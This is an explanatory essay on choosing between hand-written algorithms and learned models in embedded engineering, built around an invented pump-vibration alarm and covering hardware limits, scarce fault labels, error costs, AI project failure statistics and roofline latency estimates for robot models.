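# When machine learning is the wrong tool in an engineering project: speed, reliability and missing data

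## Hand-written algorithms, learned models and the limits of an engineering project

Machine learning makes a program by fitting it to examples. An engineer collects inputs with their correct outputs, picks a general formula with many adjustable numbers (the parameters), and runs an optimisation procedure that tunes the parameters until the formula reproduces the examples well. The result is a learned model. In the older approach, someone writes down the program's steps explicitly from a specification, which states the required output for every permitted input precisely enough to test against. The result is a hand-written algorithm. Code that an AI coding tool produces from a specification still counts as hand-written, since an engineer can read its steps and test them.

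Engineers have to choose between a hand-written algorithm and a learned model whenever a machine must turn measurements into an action. Those who try a learned model on a real device or plant often return to an ordinary program because the model is too slow for the hardware, the examples needed to train it don't exist, or nobody can show that it is reliable enough. How much these reasons matter depends on the job, so it helps to look at the numbers for one job.

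Suppose a company runs 200 pumps (the example and all its figures are invented). Each pump has a vibration sensor and a microcontroller, a small, cheap, low-power processor with on-chip memory, running at 120 MHz. The microcontroller samples the vibration 10,000 times a second. Every 100 milliseconds it must decide whether to stop the pump, then act on that decision within 20 milliseconds. Across the fleet, four bearings (the parts that hold the turning shaft) fail each year, or one per 50 pump-years. If the pumps run continuously, the microcontrollers make roughly 63 billion stop-or-run decisions in the same year.

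### One alarm, built twice

A failing bearing usually makes a pump shake harder, and the standard way to put a number on shaking is the root mean square, or RMS. The sensor measures acceleration while the usual limits apply to velocity, so the program first converts one into the other. *Vibration Sensor Dataset for Estimating Fan Coil Motor Health* (2024) describes the conversion as a running sum of the acceleration readings over time. A real program also has to filter out the slow drift that such a sum builds up. Then, for the velocity values $v_1, \dots, v_N$ in one window (1,000 of them in the pump's 100 milliseconds), it computes

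$$v_{\mathrm{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^2}$$

and compares the result with a limit. Take 5.0 mm/s, the fixed limit that field engineers used in *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025). A pump whose velocity swings smoothly between plus and minus 6 mm/s has an RMS of about 4.2 and keeps running. At plus and minus 8 mm/s the RMS is about 5.7, and the pump stops. That is the entire algorithm, and a tester with a signal generator can check every step of it.

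One source for the limit is ISO's *Mechanical vibration* (2009), the part of the international vibration standard that deals with industrial pumps. *Mechanical vibration* prescribes RMS velocity as the quantity to measure and gives guidance on setting an alarm value and a trip value, the level at which the machine should shut down. Its limits are based on a survey of about 1,500 pumps. ISO regards these as representative of pumps that run satisfactorily, but notes a lack of information about the mean time between failures. The limits therefore describe vibration in healthy pumps, not a measured level above which bearings break. A working group has drafted a successor, which ISO lists as 20816-7.

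*ECNN* (Ney and Wehn, 2025) uses a small neural network for the same kind of alarm. Its data are 251,025 recordings of 108 pumps, from the pump manufacturer KSB. Each recording has 800 vibration readings on each of three axes and a label that gives the correct answer, "normal" or "abnormal".

Their basic network is a stack of filters, each a short row of weights. The program slides each filter along the recording, and at each position it multiplies the readings under it by the weights and adds up the products. Between layers it rescales the sums and replaces negative ones with zero, and the next layer of filters then runs over the result. At the end it averages everything into one number and classes the recording as normal if that number is below 0.5. The smallest version that Ney and Wehn tested pump by pump has four layers, with filters 11 readings long and five channels between layers,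 for a total of 770 filter weights.

Those 770 values were learned in training, not chosen by hand. Training starts from arbitrary weights, runs recordings through the network, measures the squared difference between each output and its label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. Ney and Wehn repeated this over the training data 100 times. The weights then stay fixed, and each run on a new recording (an inference) is plain arithmetic. It takes about 620,000 multiplications, compared with 2,400 to square every reading for an RMS.

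The threshold rule and the network differ as much in how they are repaired as in how they are built. If the rule misses a fault, an engineer can see that the RMS was 4.8 and question the limit, but a fault missed by the network can't be traced to a single weight. Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, which treats neural networks as a new kind of programming, describes the usual remedy, which is to leave the code unchanged, add more labelled examples of the hard case and train again.

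Both approaches use data, though. ISO took its limits from a survey, and Ney and Wehn tune their threshold for each pump until the rule raises a false alarm on fewer than 10% of that pump's normal recordings, which makes the threshold a fitted parameter. The approaches differ in how much the data determine. An engineer fixed the steps of the threshold rule and knows what its one adjustable number means, whereas the data determine nearly everything about how the network behaves. The two can also be combined, as in *ECNN*, where the improved network takes as an extra input each reading's distance from that pump's normal average, an idea borrowed from the threshold rule.

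### The device and its budget

The pump's microcontroller and its program form an embedded system, a computer built into a larger machine to do one job. The program runs a control loop, a short cycle of sensing, computing and acting that repeats for as long as the machine is on. Readings first fill a buffer in memory that holds 100 milliseconds of data. The processor then computes an RMS or runs one inference on the full buffer while new readings go into a second one. Based on the result, it cuts power to the motor or leaves it running.

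Darvishi (2026) explains in *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* that when processing takes longer than the interval between windows, the system drops samples or falls behind, and the engineer has to find a model that needs less computation. The pump's 20-millisecond limit is even tighter. At 120 MHz, it allows 2.4 million clock cycles, and the switch that cuts the motor needs part of that time too.

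When a web service runs short of capacity, its operator can rent more machines, but the capacity of a microcontroller bolted to a pump is fixed. The Harvard textbook chapter *Deployment Paradigm Framework* gives examples of hardware that range from a ten-dollar board with 520 kilobytes of working memory, which draws at most 1.2 watts, to a Google installation with 131 terabytes, which draws about three megawatts.

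Many devices have less memory than that board. *BearingNAS* (Garavagno, Ragusa and colleagues, 2026) presents networks designed for chips with 4 to 8 kibibytes of working memory. One axis of the pump's vibration, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes 2,000 bytes per window, and the pair of buffers takes 4,000. A chip with 4 kibibytes has 4,096 bytes, which leaves 96 for everything else, so the window would have to shrink even before a model was added.

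Power is usually the tightest constraint on equipment that is already in service. KSB wanted to add monitoring to installed pumps where changing the power circuit was impractical, so Ney and Wehn had to design for batteries. The total cost of hardware depends on the number of units. At ten dollars each, controllers for all 200 pumps cost 2,000 dollars, so price is a weak reason not to use a better chip in this fleet. At the same price per unit, a manufacturer that ships a million sensors would spend 10 million dollars.

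Sending the readings to a data centre would remove the limits on memory and computing power, but not the limit on time. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a data centre 1,500 kilometres away takes 15 milliseconds before any computing starts. *Deployment Paradigm Framework* puts the software overhead of typical cloud services at a further 60 to 150 milliseconds. The decision to stop the pump therefore has to be made at or near the pump, though the same readings could be used anywhere to plan next month's maintenance.

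### Two kinds of missing data

In statistics, "missing data" normally means gaps in an existing dataset. If a sensor loses its connection for ten minutes, for example, the table has blanks where the readings should be. An analyst can drop the affected rows or estimate the missing values from neighbouring ones. The missing-data problem that stops engineering projects is that nobody recorded the examples the model needs, or somebody recorded them without noting what they showed. Estimating from neighbouring values doesn't help with this problem. If the records contain no bearing failures, for example, an analyst has nothing to estimate one from.

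*Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) had to deal with gaps in the sensor record and a lack of ready-made fault labels. A fixed rule was enough for the gaps. It excluded any window that overlapped a gap of more than 300 seconds. The labels took far more work. The project assembled them from operator logs, fault codes from the plant's controllers and maintenance records, accepted a fault only when two of the three sources agreed, and sent unresolved cases to experts.

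That plant at least had records to cross-check, whereas *Grounded Well-Condition Anomaly Detection on the Volve Field* (2026) started from the real operating history of an offshore field with no fault labels. The review *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) explains that this is common because owners typically repair equipment before it breaks down, so recordings that run all the way to a failure are scarce and expensive. Even in KSB's large collection, only 108 of the 633 pumps have both normal and abnormal recordings.

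Projects that lack data from real failures often use substitutes, so their labels may not record real failures. The 2,000 vibration segments that Garavagno and colleagues used come from a test rig on which researchers had cut faults into the bearings with electric sparks. In *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps*, real vibration never crossed the 5.0 mm/s limit, so the project added artificial critical alerts to train its models. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026), a study of a dairy plant, labelled a record anomalous whenever its overall vibration was at or below 0.5 mm/s, which put 45% of the records in that class. A model can score perfectly against those labels by reproducing the threshold, so its score doesn't show whether the threshold identifies failing machines.

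### Three complaints and the best reply to them

"Too slow" is the easiest of the three complaints to settle, because it compares two measurable times. It can be true. The most accurate network that Garavagno and colleagues built took 625 milliseconds per inference on a 5 MHz sensor chip, though the pump's processor is much faster than that. "No labels" can be checked by counting the labelled examples, and four failures a year provide few.

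An engineer has to demonstrate the reliability of each component, whether it is learned or hand-written. The Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *When to use Machine Learning* calls learned models "unreliable functions" that often work and sometimes make mistakes, and advises against them where correctness is essential and ordinary code can meet an existing specification. This advice is sound, but ordinary program logic can fail too. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, whose software lost 465 million dollars in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

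The best reply to all three complaints is that some tasks have no specification to write from. People recognise a face or a spoken word without being able to state the rule they use, so a programmer cannot code it. Sculley and colleagues write that machine learning is required in exactly those cases where software logic cannot effectively express the desired behaviour without external data. *When to use Machine Learning* adds that earlier attempts to program such tasks usually made only limited progress. Karpathy's *Software 2.0* describes how neural networks had displaced or were displacing older methods in images, speech, translation and the game of Go by 2017. A slow or imperfect speech recogniser is better than a specification for one that nobody can finish. Speech is a weaker example than the others, however, because the systems that neural networks replaced were already statistical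 models with fitted parameters. Neural networks extended learning from part of the speech recognition system to nearly all of it.

Karpathy has since narrowed down where this success should repeat. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he argues that a network can become extremely good at a task it can practise, meaning that it can start each attempt afresh, make a great many attempts, and have every one scored automatically. Bearing failures on working pumps meet all three conditions poorly. A wrecked bearing cannot be reset, only four failures occur each year, and if the alarm stops a pump early, it may be impossible to tell whether the bearing would have failed.

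Deciding when to stop the pump falls somewhere between speech recognition and simple arithmetic. "Stop when RMS velocity exceeds 5.0 mm/s" is a complete specification, and a few lines of code meet it. But the company wants the pump to stop before its bearing fails and otherwise keep running, and nobody knows how to define that in terms of vibration readings.

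## Deciding whether the problem needs learning at all

The pump company has a rule that it can program and a goal that it can't yet turn into a rule. Before it collects any training data, it can find out how much the gap between them matters. An engineer would take these steps in order:

1. Write down what the machine must do, in terms that a tester could check.
2. Ask whether a rule over quantities the machine already measures would meet that requirement.
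3. If not, ask whether a different sensor would make such a rule possible.
4. Build the simplest version that might work and put it into use.
5. Record every case it gets wrong and what the mistake cost.

A learned model is worth considering if the mistakes on that record cost more than the model would.

### The requirement and the price of a mistake

No alarm will meet the company's goal perfectly, so a usable requirement has to state how many mistakes the company will accept. That depends on prices. Suppose that catching a failing bearing in time saves 20,000 dollars, and that a needless stop costs 2,000 dollars in lost pumping and a technician's visit (both figures are invented). If $p$ is the probability that the bearing really is about to fail, stopping the pump pays when

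$$20{,}000\,p > 2{,}000\,(1-p)$$

which holds for any $p$ above 1/11, or about 9%. Over a year, an alarm that caught all four failures would save 80,000 dollars, and 40 needless stops would wipe out the saving.

The microcontrollers make about 63 billion decisions a year, so a limit of forty needless stops a year allows one in roughly 1.6 billion decisions. A model that was right 99.9% of the time on healthy pumps, with its errors scattered at random, would stop each pump about every 100 seconds.

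Learning suits jobs in which a right answer helps much more than a wrong one hurts, such as branch prediction. A processor works on instructions ahead of time, so when it reaches an "if" in a program it has to predict which way the program will go. Some modern processors use a small neural network for this. A correct prediction keeps the processor from sitting idle. After a wrong one, the processor discards a little work and takes the other path, and the program's result is the same either way. The correct path also becomes known almost at once, so every prediction gets a label.

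The pump stop has none of these advantages. A needless stop is expensive, a missed failure wrecks a bearing, and an early stop leaves no reliable label. *Keep Your AI Projects on Track* (Bojinov, 2023) recommends full automation where errors have minor consequences and a human decision-maker where the consequences are serious. The system has only 20 milliseconds to act, which is too short for a human to decide, so the alarm has to be reliable enough to stop the pump on its own.

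The company might therefore write: "Stop the pump at least an hour before the bearing seizes in three failures out of four, with at most ten needless stops a year across the fleet." A tester can check that against the maintenance log. But to write it, the engineers need people who know the job and agree on what it is. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) describes two projects by the same developers at a fashion company. Their tool for distributing products to shops succeeded. About ten specialists did that work, all in essentially the same way and under one boss. A tool to raise sales relative to payroll costs failed. It involved nearly 200 store managers, who reported to different people, ran very different shops and considered the measure peripheral to their work. The researchers picked these two projects to illustrate a pattern, so the projects don't show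 how common the pattern is. Still, the pump company should ask whether all 200 pumps do the same job before it writes one requirement for them.

### A better sensor

Sometimes the requirement is already a clear rule, and the project only needs a way to measure the quantity in that rule directly. In *When Not to Use Machine Learning*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes wanting an alarm that would beep if the baby gate at home stayed open for more than 60 seconds. Ng planned to photograph the gate open and shut, train a neural network to tell the pictures apart, and run it on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. After wiring up the system, Ng came across a refrigerator-door alarm that does the same job by detecting when a magnet moves away from a sensor.

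An alarm that beeps when a gate has been open for 60 seconds needs only a timer and a way to detect whether the gate is open. A magnetic sensor can detect this directly. With a camera, a neural network would have to reduce hundreds of thousands of brightness values to "open" or "shut", and those values vary with the daylight and with whoever is standing in the way. The sensor can fail too, if the magnet slips or the battery runs out, but anyone can test it by opening the gate.

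The choice of sensor is less clear for the pumps. A temperature probe on the bearing housing is cheap and supports a one-line rule, but a bearing may heat up only late in its decline. No sensor directly measures whether a bearing will fail tomorrow, but the causes of failure may be easier to measure. If the maintenance log showed that some bearings failed after their pumps had run dry, a flow switch could stop a dry pump before any damage began, leaving fewer failures for the vibration alarm to detect.

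### A driver with two numbers

Even with suitable sensors, engineers can choose a far larger model than they need. In *You might not need machine learning*, Wellons started from a video of simulated cars driving around a two-dimensional track. Each car has five sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall. A three-layer neural network turns the five distances into steering and throttle. A genetic algorithm finds the network's weights by repeatedly keeping the best drivers and varying them at random.

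Wellons replaced the network with a first-degree polynomial, meaning a formula that only multiplies inputs by constants and adds them up. It uses three of the sensors. If $d_1$ and $d_3$ are the distances along the two forward diagonals and $d_2$ is the distance straight ahead, then

$$\text{steering} = C_0\,(d_1 - d_3), \qquad \text{throttle} = C_1\,d_2$$

With 80 units of free track on one diagonal and 30 on the other, a $C_0$ of 0.9 gives a steering command of 45 towards the open side. If the distances are equal, the command is zero and the car goes straight. The throttle drops as the wall ahead gets closer.

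Even this driver has fitted parameters. Wellons's program draws $C_0$ and $C_1$ at random, and Wellons suggests finding a fast driver by trying a few thousand pairs and keeping the one that finishes soonest. Most values between 0 and 1 produce a driver that gets around the track. The search has to find only two numbers, while even a small network with five inputs, four units in its middle layer and two outputs has 28 weights. An engineer can also work out what the polynomial will do for every possible input.

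The simulated track meets all of Karpathy's conditions for practice (fresh starts, many attempts and automatic scores), so a network can learn this job well, but the job doesn't need one. Wellons says the polynomial loses nothing in capability, but reports no timed race against the original network. The simulation also gives the driver exact distances to the walls. A real car with a camera would first have to work out where the walls were, and nobody has a formula as simple as the two-number polynomial for doing that.

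### What practitioners advise

The first of the 43 rules in Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's practice, is "Don't be afraid to launch a product without machine learning." This is because a new product has no data of its own, and a model trained on data from a different problem will probably do worse than a heuristic, a simple rule such as ranking apps by number of installs. Zinkevich estimates that if machine learning would improve a product by 100%, a heuristic will get halfway there.

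The half is a rule of thumb with no measurements behind it, but a company can work out its own figure from the record in step 5. Suppose the pumps run for a year on the 5.0 mm/s limit, which catches three of the four failures and causes eight needless stops. The limit saves 60,000 dollars and the stops cost 16,000, for a net gain of 44,000. A perfect alarm would have gained 80,000. A learned model could therefore add at most 36,000 dollars a year, which is less than an engineer's annual salary in the United States, and a real model would gain only part of that. The amount might still justify a model that ran for many years. If a failure cost 500,000 dollars because it flooded a plant, catching the one missed bearing could justify the model by itself.

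Zinkevich also recommends measuring as much as possible in the existing system before designing a model, because it is easier to start collecting data now than to recover it later. The simple pump alarm should therefore save the vibration readings around every stop and every failure. If the company later wants a learned model, those recordings will be its first labelled examples.

In Yan's *The First Rule of Machine Learning*, engineers at Tumblr, GitHub and Spotify advise trying to solve a problem without machine learning first. The GitHub engineer argued that solving a problem by hand forces a team to get to know its data, and that a baseline without learning helps the team judge honestly whether a model is an improvement. In one of Yan's anecdotes, scammers repeatedly evaded a company's models by building new websites, but they reused the same images under the same filenames, so the company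 caught them with a list of filenames. Such stories show that simple rules can beat models, but not how often, because people volunteered them on social media in response to advice they already agreed with. Published comparisons with good baselines are better evidence of how often simple rules win.

A Microsoft team arrived at five questions after more than 50 machine-learning projects in three years. Its article, which happens to share the title *When to use Machine Learning* with the Carnegie Mellon chapter, lists them:

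- What problem are you solving?
- Will machine learning solve it better than a rules-based solution?
- Do you have access to the data?
- Are the data clean?
- Is there previous work to build on?

The team calls its checks a reliable predictor of success but gives no figures. On the second question, it has found that learning tends to do best when there are many relevant signals, a complex relation between the signals and the output, and only a few metrics to optimise. The pump meets the last condition, since its metrics are missed failures and needless stops, but it has only one sensor. The complexity of the relation depends on the fleet. If every pump runs at constant speed and load, a single vibration limit may capture most of the relation, but if speeds and liquids vary, "normal" vibration is much harder to define.

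In the talk *All of Our ML Ideas Are Bad (and We Should Feel Bad)*, Underwood (2019) argued that the vast majority of proposed uses of machine learning in production engineering would never work, because they were "structurally unsuited to their intended purposes". Production engineering, also called site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping services running, and Underwood led machine learning for the Google engineers who do it.

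Much of the argument depends on how many labelled examples are available. One popular idea was a model to spot bad software releases before they reached all users. By Underwood's rough estimate, an organisation makes between hundreds and a thousand releases a year, of which perhaps ten to a hundred are bad, and it may not be sure which ones. Underwood wanted thousands to millions of examples with trustworthy labels. The pump fleet has even fewer examples of failure than the release checker. Often it was also better to fix the problem at its source. A team that gets too many false trouble tickets should stop generating them, and a team that ships broken software should write more tests.

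In a follow-up talk, Underwood and a colleague, Steven Ross, asked whether anyone had shown each idea working in realistic use, whether enough data existed to beat heuristics by a wide margin, whether labeling the data was practical, and how expensive and reliable the result would be. They concluded that heuristics were brittle but almost as good as learning for many applications. The best use they found for learning was autoscaling, which predicts demand and adds or removes computing capacity ahead of time. Demand follows daily patterns, and ordinary monitoring records both the demand and whether the service kept up, so nobody has to label the data by hand, which is also true of branch prediction.

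This argument is partly out of date because it depends on each task needing its own labelled examples. A large language model, trained on a broad range of text, can suggest what went wrong in an outage without having seen thousands of similar ones. In 2025 Underwood, who had moved to Anthropic, said on the Google Prodcast episode *The One With AI and Todd Underwood* that such models were useful for drafting configurations and for pointing an engineer to the right graphs after an alert. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how Google is developing agents that respond to failures autonomously.

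The pump stop is a form of anomaly detection, the automatic spotting of readings that depart from normal. Underwood's opinion of anomaly detection had barely changed. In the same 2025 interview, Underwood said existing products either raised far too many false alarms, for instance by flagging a spike that was only the start of the working day, or missed far too much.

### How often AI projects fail

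For RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), researchers interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. They grouped the failures in industry under five causes:

- leaders who misunderstand or fail to explain what problem the project should solve
- engineers who pursue new technology for its own sake
- data that are too poor or too few
- too little investment in infrastructure
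- technology that isn't yet up to the task

*AI Apocalypse*, a summary of the study, lists leadership problems as the most common cause of failure and data problems as the second. It also reports that engineers often use the latest methods when simpler ones would do. Writing down the requirement and building the simple version first guard against the first two causes. The interviews are good evidence of why experienced people think projects fail, but they can't show how often projects fail.

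People nevertheless cite RAND for a failure rate. Its report repeats a claim that, by some estimates, more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other information technology projects. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* correctly attributes this number to research that RAND cites, not to the 65 interviews. Bojinov had already written in 2023, without naming a source, that some estimates put the failure rate "as high as 80%", almost double the rate for corporate IT projects a decade earlier. Kahn (2022), in *Want your company’s A.I. project to succeed?*, mentioned "a slew of recent surveys" with failure rates of 83% to 92% but didn't name them. The column profiles a chief executive who sells software meant to make AI projects succeed.

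The claim that 85% of AI projects fail probably comes from a forecast by Gartner, a research and advisory firm. In February 2018, Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams in charge. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests that later writers misread this prediction. A project can produce some erroneous outcomes and still be worth having. Gartner's own surveys found much more success. Later in 2018, about 70% of 307 digital commerce organisations told Gartner (2018) that their AI projects were very or extremely successful, and Gartner (2022) reported that 54% of AI projects made it from pilot to production.

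In 2025 the press widely reported a still more dramatic figure, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Wiblin (2026) criticises the report behind it, which was written entirely by people who develop or sell the kind of AI system it recommends. The report found that 20% of the organisations had piloted a custom AI tool and 5% had successfully put one into use. As Wiblin points out, a quarter of those that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, and most of the supposed failures had never run one. The 5% seems to come from 52 interviews, so it may represent two or three companies.

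The best recent figures come from a survey of 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations in late 2025. Gartner (2026) reports that 28% of their AI use cases fully succeeded and met expectations for financial return, while 20% failed outright. The other 52% fell in between, and counting these as failures gives a failure rate of 72%. Among the managers who had seen setbacks, 38% blamed poor or scarce data. Failures were most common in systems meant to repair themselves or run workflows through AI agents, which fits Underwood's scepticism about automating operations.

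These are managers' opinions of their own projects, and many organisations don't have firmer evidence. Machine Learning Times reports that only 48% of data scientists surveyed by the consultancy Rexer said their organisation measured the performance of its analytic projects "always" or "most of the time". The surveys also cover offices and data centres, so none gives a failure rate for models in pumps.

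### When the rules outgrow their maintainers

Starting with a simple rule also has a risk, because people are tempted to add another rule for every recorded mistake. In the 2019 talk, Underwood illustrated this with a program that sorts apples from oranges. The rule "apples are red, oranges are orange" works until someone brings a green apple, then a green orange and a yellow one. Checking for bumpy skin seems to separate the two fruits until a wet apple looks bumpy to the camera and someone brings a smooth orange.

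The same could happen to the pump alarm. Suppose that in the one failure it missed, the RMS climbed from 1.5 to 4.5 mm/s in a week and never reached the limit. An engineer adds a rule to stop any pump whose RMS has doubled within a week. But the rule also stops pumps that have just restarted after a quiet spell and pumps that handle a thicker liquid in winter, so it needs an exception for each. Yan suggests that a team consider learning when its "195 handcrafted rules" have become impossible to update without breaking something, and a set of that size contains 18,915 pairs of rules that might conflict.

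According to Zinkevich's third rule, a simple heuristic can get a product launched, but a complex one is unmaintainable, and a team that has data will find a learned model easier to update. The Carnegie Mellon chapter *When to use Machine Learning* describes two kinds of problem where hand-written rules are likely to become unmaintainable. Some problems are too big, as the editors of early web directories discovered before search engines displaced them. Others, such as predicting musical taste, change too quickly. AI coding tools have made long rule sets easier to write and revise, but someone still has to know what the rules should be.

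This case for switching to learning depends on a steady supply of examples. A music service gets one whenever a listener skips a song, while the pump fleet gets four failures a year. An engineer who writes a rule to catch the one missed bearing is fitting it to a single example, and a network trained on the same record would have no more data to learn from. The company can reasonably keep a second or third rule if it has a physical reason to expect that rule to work on other pumps. Otherwise, the alarm needs more recorded failures, whether it uses rules or a network.

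## Estimating whether a model can run fast enough

The pump company may never record enough failures to train a network, but it can estimate whether one would run fast enough. The estimate requires only the model's size and two numbers from the processor's data sheet. It is rough, but it can rule out a model before anyone collects data for it.

### The roofline estimate

To run a neural network, a processor fetches the weights from memory and does arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the time. For a single operation, such as the multiplications in one layer, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculate the time as

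$$T = \max\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{compute speed}},\ \frac{\text{bytes}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

FLOPs are floating-point operations, meaning individual multiplications or additions. The bytes are the data that the operation moves between memory and processor, and the memory bandwidth is how many bytes can move per second. The times for all the operations add up to the time for one inference. Engineers call this a roofline model because of the shape of its graph, in which speed climbs as an operation does more arithmetic per byte, then levels off at the processor's top speed.

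Jiang and colleagues apply the formula to π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. π0 has 2.7 billion parameters. The image encoder has 0.4 billion of them, the language model that combines the images with the instruction has 2 billion, and the action part that produces the next 50 movements has 0.3 billion. The action part starts from random numbers and refines them in ten passes, so the processor reads the action part's weights ten times per inference.

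Nvidia's Jetson Thor is a computer small enough to ride on a robot. It can do up to 400 trillion FLOPs a second and read 270 gigabytes a second from memory. If each parameter takes up 2 bytes, the reading alone takes

$$\frac{(2.4 + 10 \times 0.3) \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bytes}}{270 \times 10^9\ \text{bytes per second}} = 0.040\ \text{seconds}$$

The arithmetic takes less time than reading the parameters from memory. π0 splits three camera images and the instruction into about 800 pieces, called tokens, and does one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. The first 2.4 billion parameters therefore require 3.8 trillion operations, which Thor could do in about 10 milliseconds, while reading those parameters takes 18 milliseconds. In the action part, each pass handles only 50 movements, so the arithmetic takes a far smaller fraction of the reading time. Reading from memory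 therefore limits the speed throughout, and π0 cannot run faster than about 25 times a second (25 Hz) on this computer.

VLA-Perf, the tool that Jiang and colleagues built around the formula, predicts 53 milliseconds, or 19 Hz. Its estimate is slower because it also counts the intermediate results that each operation reads and writes. The tool gives these inference rates for π0 and for a hypothetical version with 9.1 billion parameters:

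| Processor | Memory bandwidth | π0 (2.7 billion) | Larger version (9.1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor (on the robot) | 270 GB/s | 19.0 Hz | 3.9 Hz |
| RTX 4090 (desktop PC) | 1,008 GB/s | 32.2 Hz | 8.0 Hz |
| B100 (data centre) | 8,000 GB/s | 314.4 Hz | 73.6 Hz |

The B100 reads memory 30 times as fast as Thor but runs π0 only about 17 times as fast, because arithmetic becomes the bottleneck for the image and language parts. The larger version has 3.4 times as many parameters as π0 but takes about five times as long to run on Thor. Most of the extra time goes to the action part, which has grown from 0.3 to 1.5 billion parameters and must still be read from memory ten times. Total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to speed when a model runs one of its parts repeatedly.

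A roofline estimate assumes that the processor always works at its peak speed, which no real program achieves. Jiang and colleagues compared their predictions with measurements of π0 on an RTX 4090, using software that other researchers had tuned for that processor. π0 ran at 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. If tuned software did equally well on Thor, π0 would run at about 14 to 16 Hz.

Less specialised software falls much further short of the estimated speed. Huixi Technology's *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) gives 858 milliseconds for one inference of π0.5, a successor to π0 with parts of similar size, on Nvidia's older Jetson AGX Orin. With π0's sizes and Orin's figures of 43 trillion FLOPs and 203 gigabytes a second, the roofline formula gives about 120 milliseconds. Huixi makes a competing chip, so it benefits from a slow figure for Orin, but independent measurements are also well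 above the estimate. In *Beyond LLM Serving*, Jung, Moon and colleagues (2027) compiled π0.5 into faster code and measured the slowest complete exchange between a simulated robot and the model in each trial. These averaged 457 milliseconds on Orin and 181 on Thor, including the time spent sending the images and processing the data before and after inference.

These errors all make the estimated running time too short. If the estimate for a large model misses the deadline, better software won't make that model fast enough on the same processor, so the engineer doesn't need to test it. If the estimate meets the deadline with little to spare, the engineer still has to time the model on the actual device.

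### What delay does to a controller

Whether 19 Hz is enough depends on the job. Jiang and colleagues call 10 Hz acceptable and 100 Hz high performance, comparing these rates with cameras that capture 24 to 60 images a second. Jung and colleagues want an answer within about 33 milliseconds for tasks in which the robot touches things. An engineer can estimate the rate a particular machine needs from the speed of the motion its controller has to correct.

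Suppose a robot arm wobbles back and forth twice a second, and the controller pushes against each wobble. If the push comes late, it lands at the wrong point in the cycle. Engineers express this error as phase lag, counting a full cycle as 360 degrees:

$$\text{lag in degrees} = 360 \times \text{frequency in hertz} \times \text{delay in seconds}$$

A delay of 40 milliseconds gives a lag of 360 × 2 × 0.040, or 29 degrees, and a delay of 95 milliseconds gives 68 degrees. At 180 degrees, a push meant to bring the arm back would drive it further out, and the wobble would grow. The model's delay causes trouble well below 180 degrees, because the motors and the arm also add lag. Designers commonly leave 30 to 60 degrees in reserve, and a slow model can use up all of it. The controller can tolerate less delay when the motion is faster. At five wobbles a second, a delay of 95 milliseconds would add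 171 degrees of lag.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to make a real robot arm insert pegs, screw in table legs and fit drawers, using camera images. The network chose a movement ten times a second, and a conventional controller turned it into motor commands. The network responded to a change in the scene after about 40 milliseconds: 30 for the images to reach the PC, 5 to process them and 5 for inference. The arm moved smoothly with this delay.

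When Yin and colleagues artificially raised the inference time to 60 milliseconds, the arm became jittery and performed substantially worse. The total delay must have been about 95 milliseconds. They give no success rates for the slowed version, so the size of the drop in performance is unknown. They also hadn't varied the delay during training, and a network trained with long delays might have performed better. In the original system, three quarters of the delay came from the cameras, and a roofline estimate of the network would leave that part out.

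A high inference rate doesn't guarantee a short delay. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a robot with a good connection to a B100 in a data centre would get each answer after 23 milliseconds. It would get 43 answers a second if it waited for each one before sending the next images, and up to 314 if it sent images without waiting, but each answer would still be based on images at least 23 milliseconds old.

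The pump alarm triggers a single stop rather than correcting a wobble, so phase lag doesn't matter as long as the stop takes effect within 20 milliseconds.

### The pump's 2.4 million cycles

A processor running at 120 MHz completes 2.4 million clock cycles in 20 milliseconds. A small microcontroller usually stores a small network's weights in memory on the same chip, so arithmetic tends to determine the running time, and an engineer can estimate it by counting clock cycles instead of bytes read from memory.

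The threshold rule uses less than 1% of the time allowed. At a generous estimate of 20 cycles for each of the 1,000 readings in a window, it takes 20,000 cycles, or 0.17 milliseconds.

To do the same for a network, the company needs to know how many cycles a multiplication takes. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) converted small networks into ordinary C code and timed them on a 128 MHz microcontroller, a close match for the pump's. Comparing their timings for networks of different sizes suggests that each multiplication takes about 13 cycles, including fetching the numbers and running the loop.

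Ney and Wehn's pump-monitoring network needs 620,000 multiplications. At 13 cycles each, they would take 67 milliseconds on the pump's chip, more than three times the limit. An estimate based on the network's 770 weights would have been far too low.

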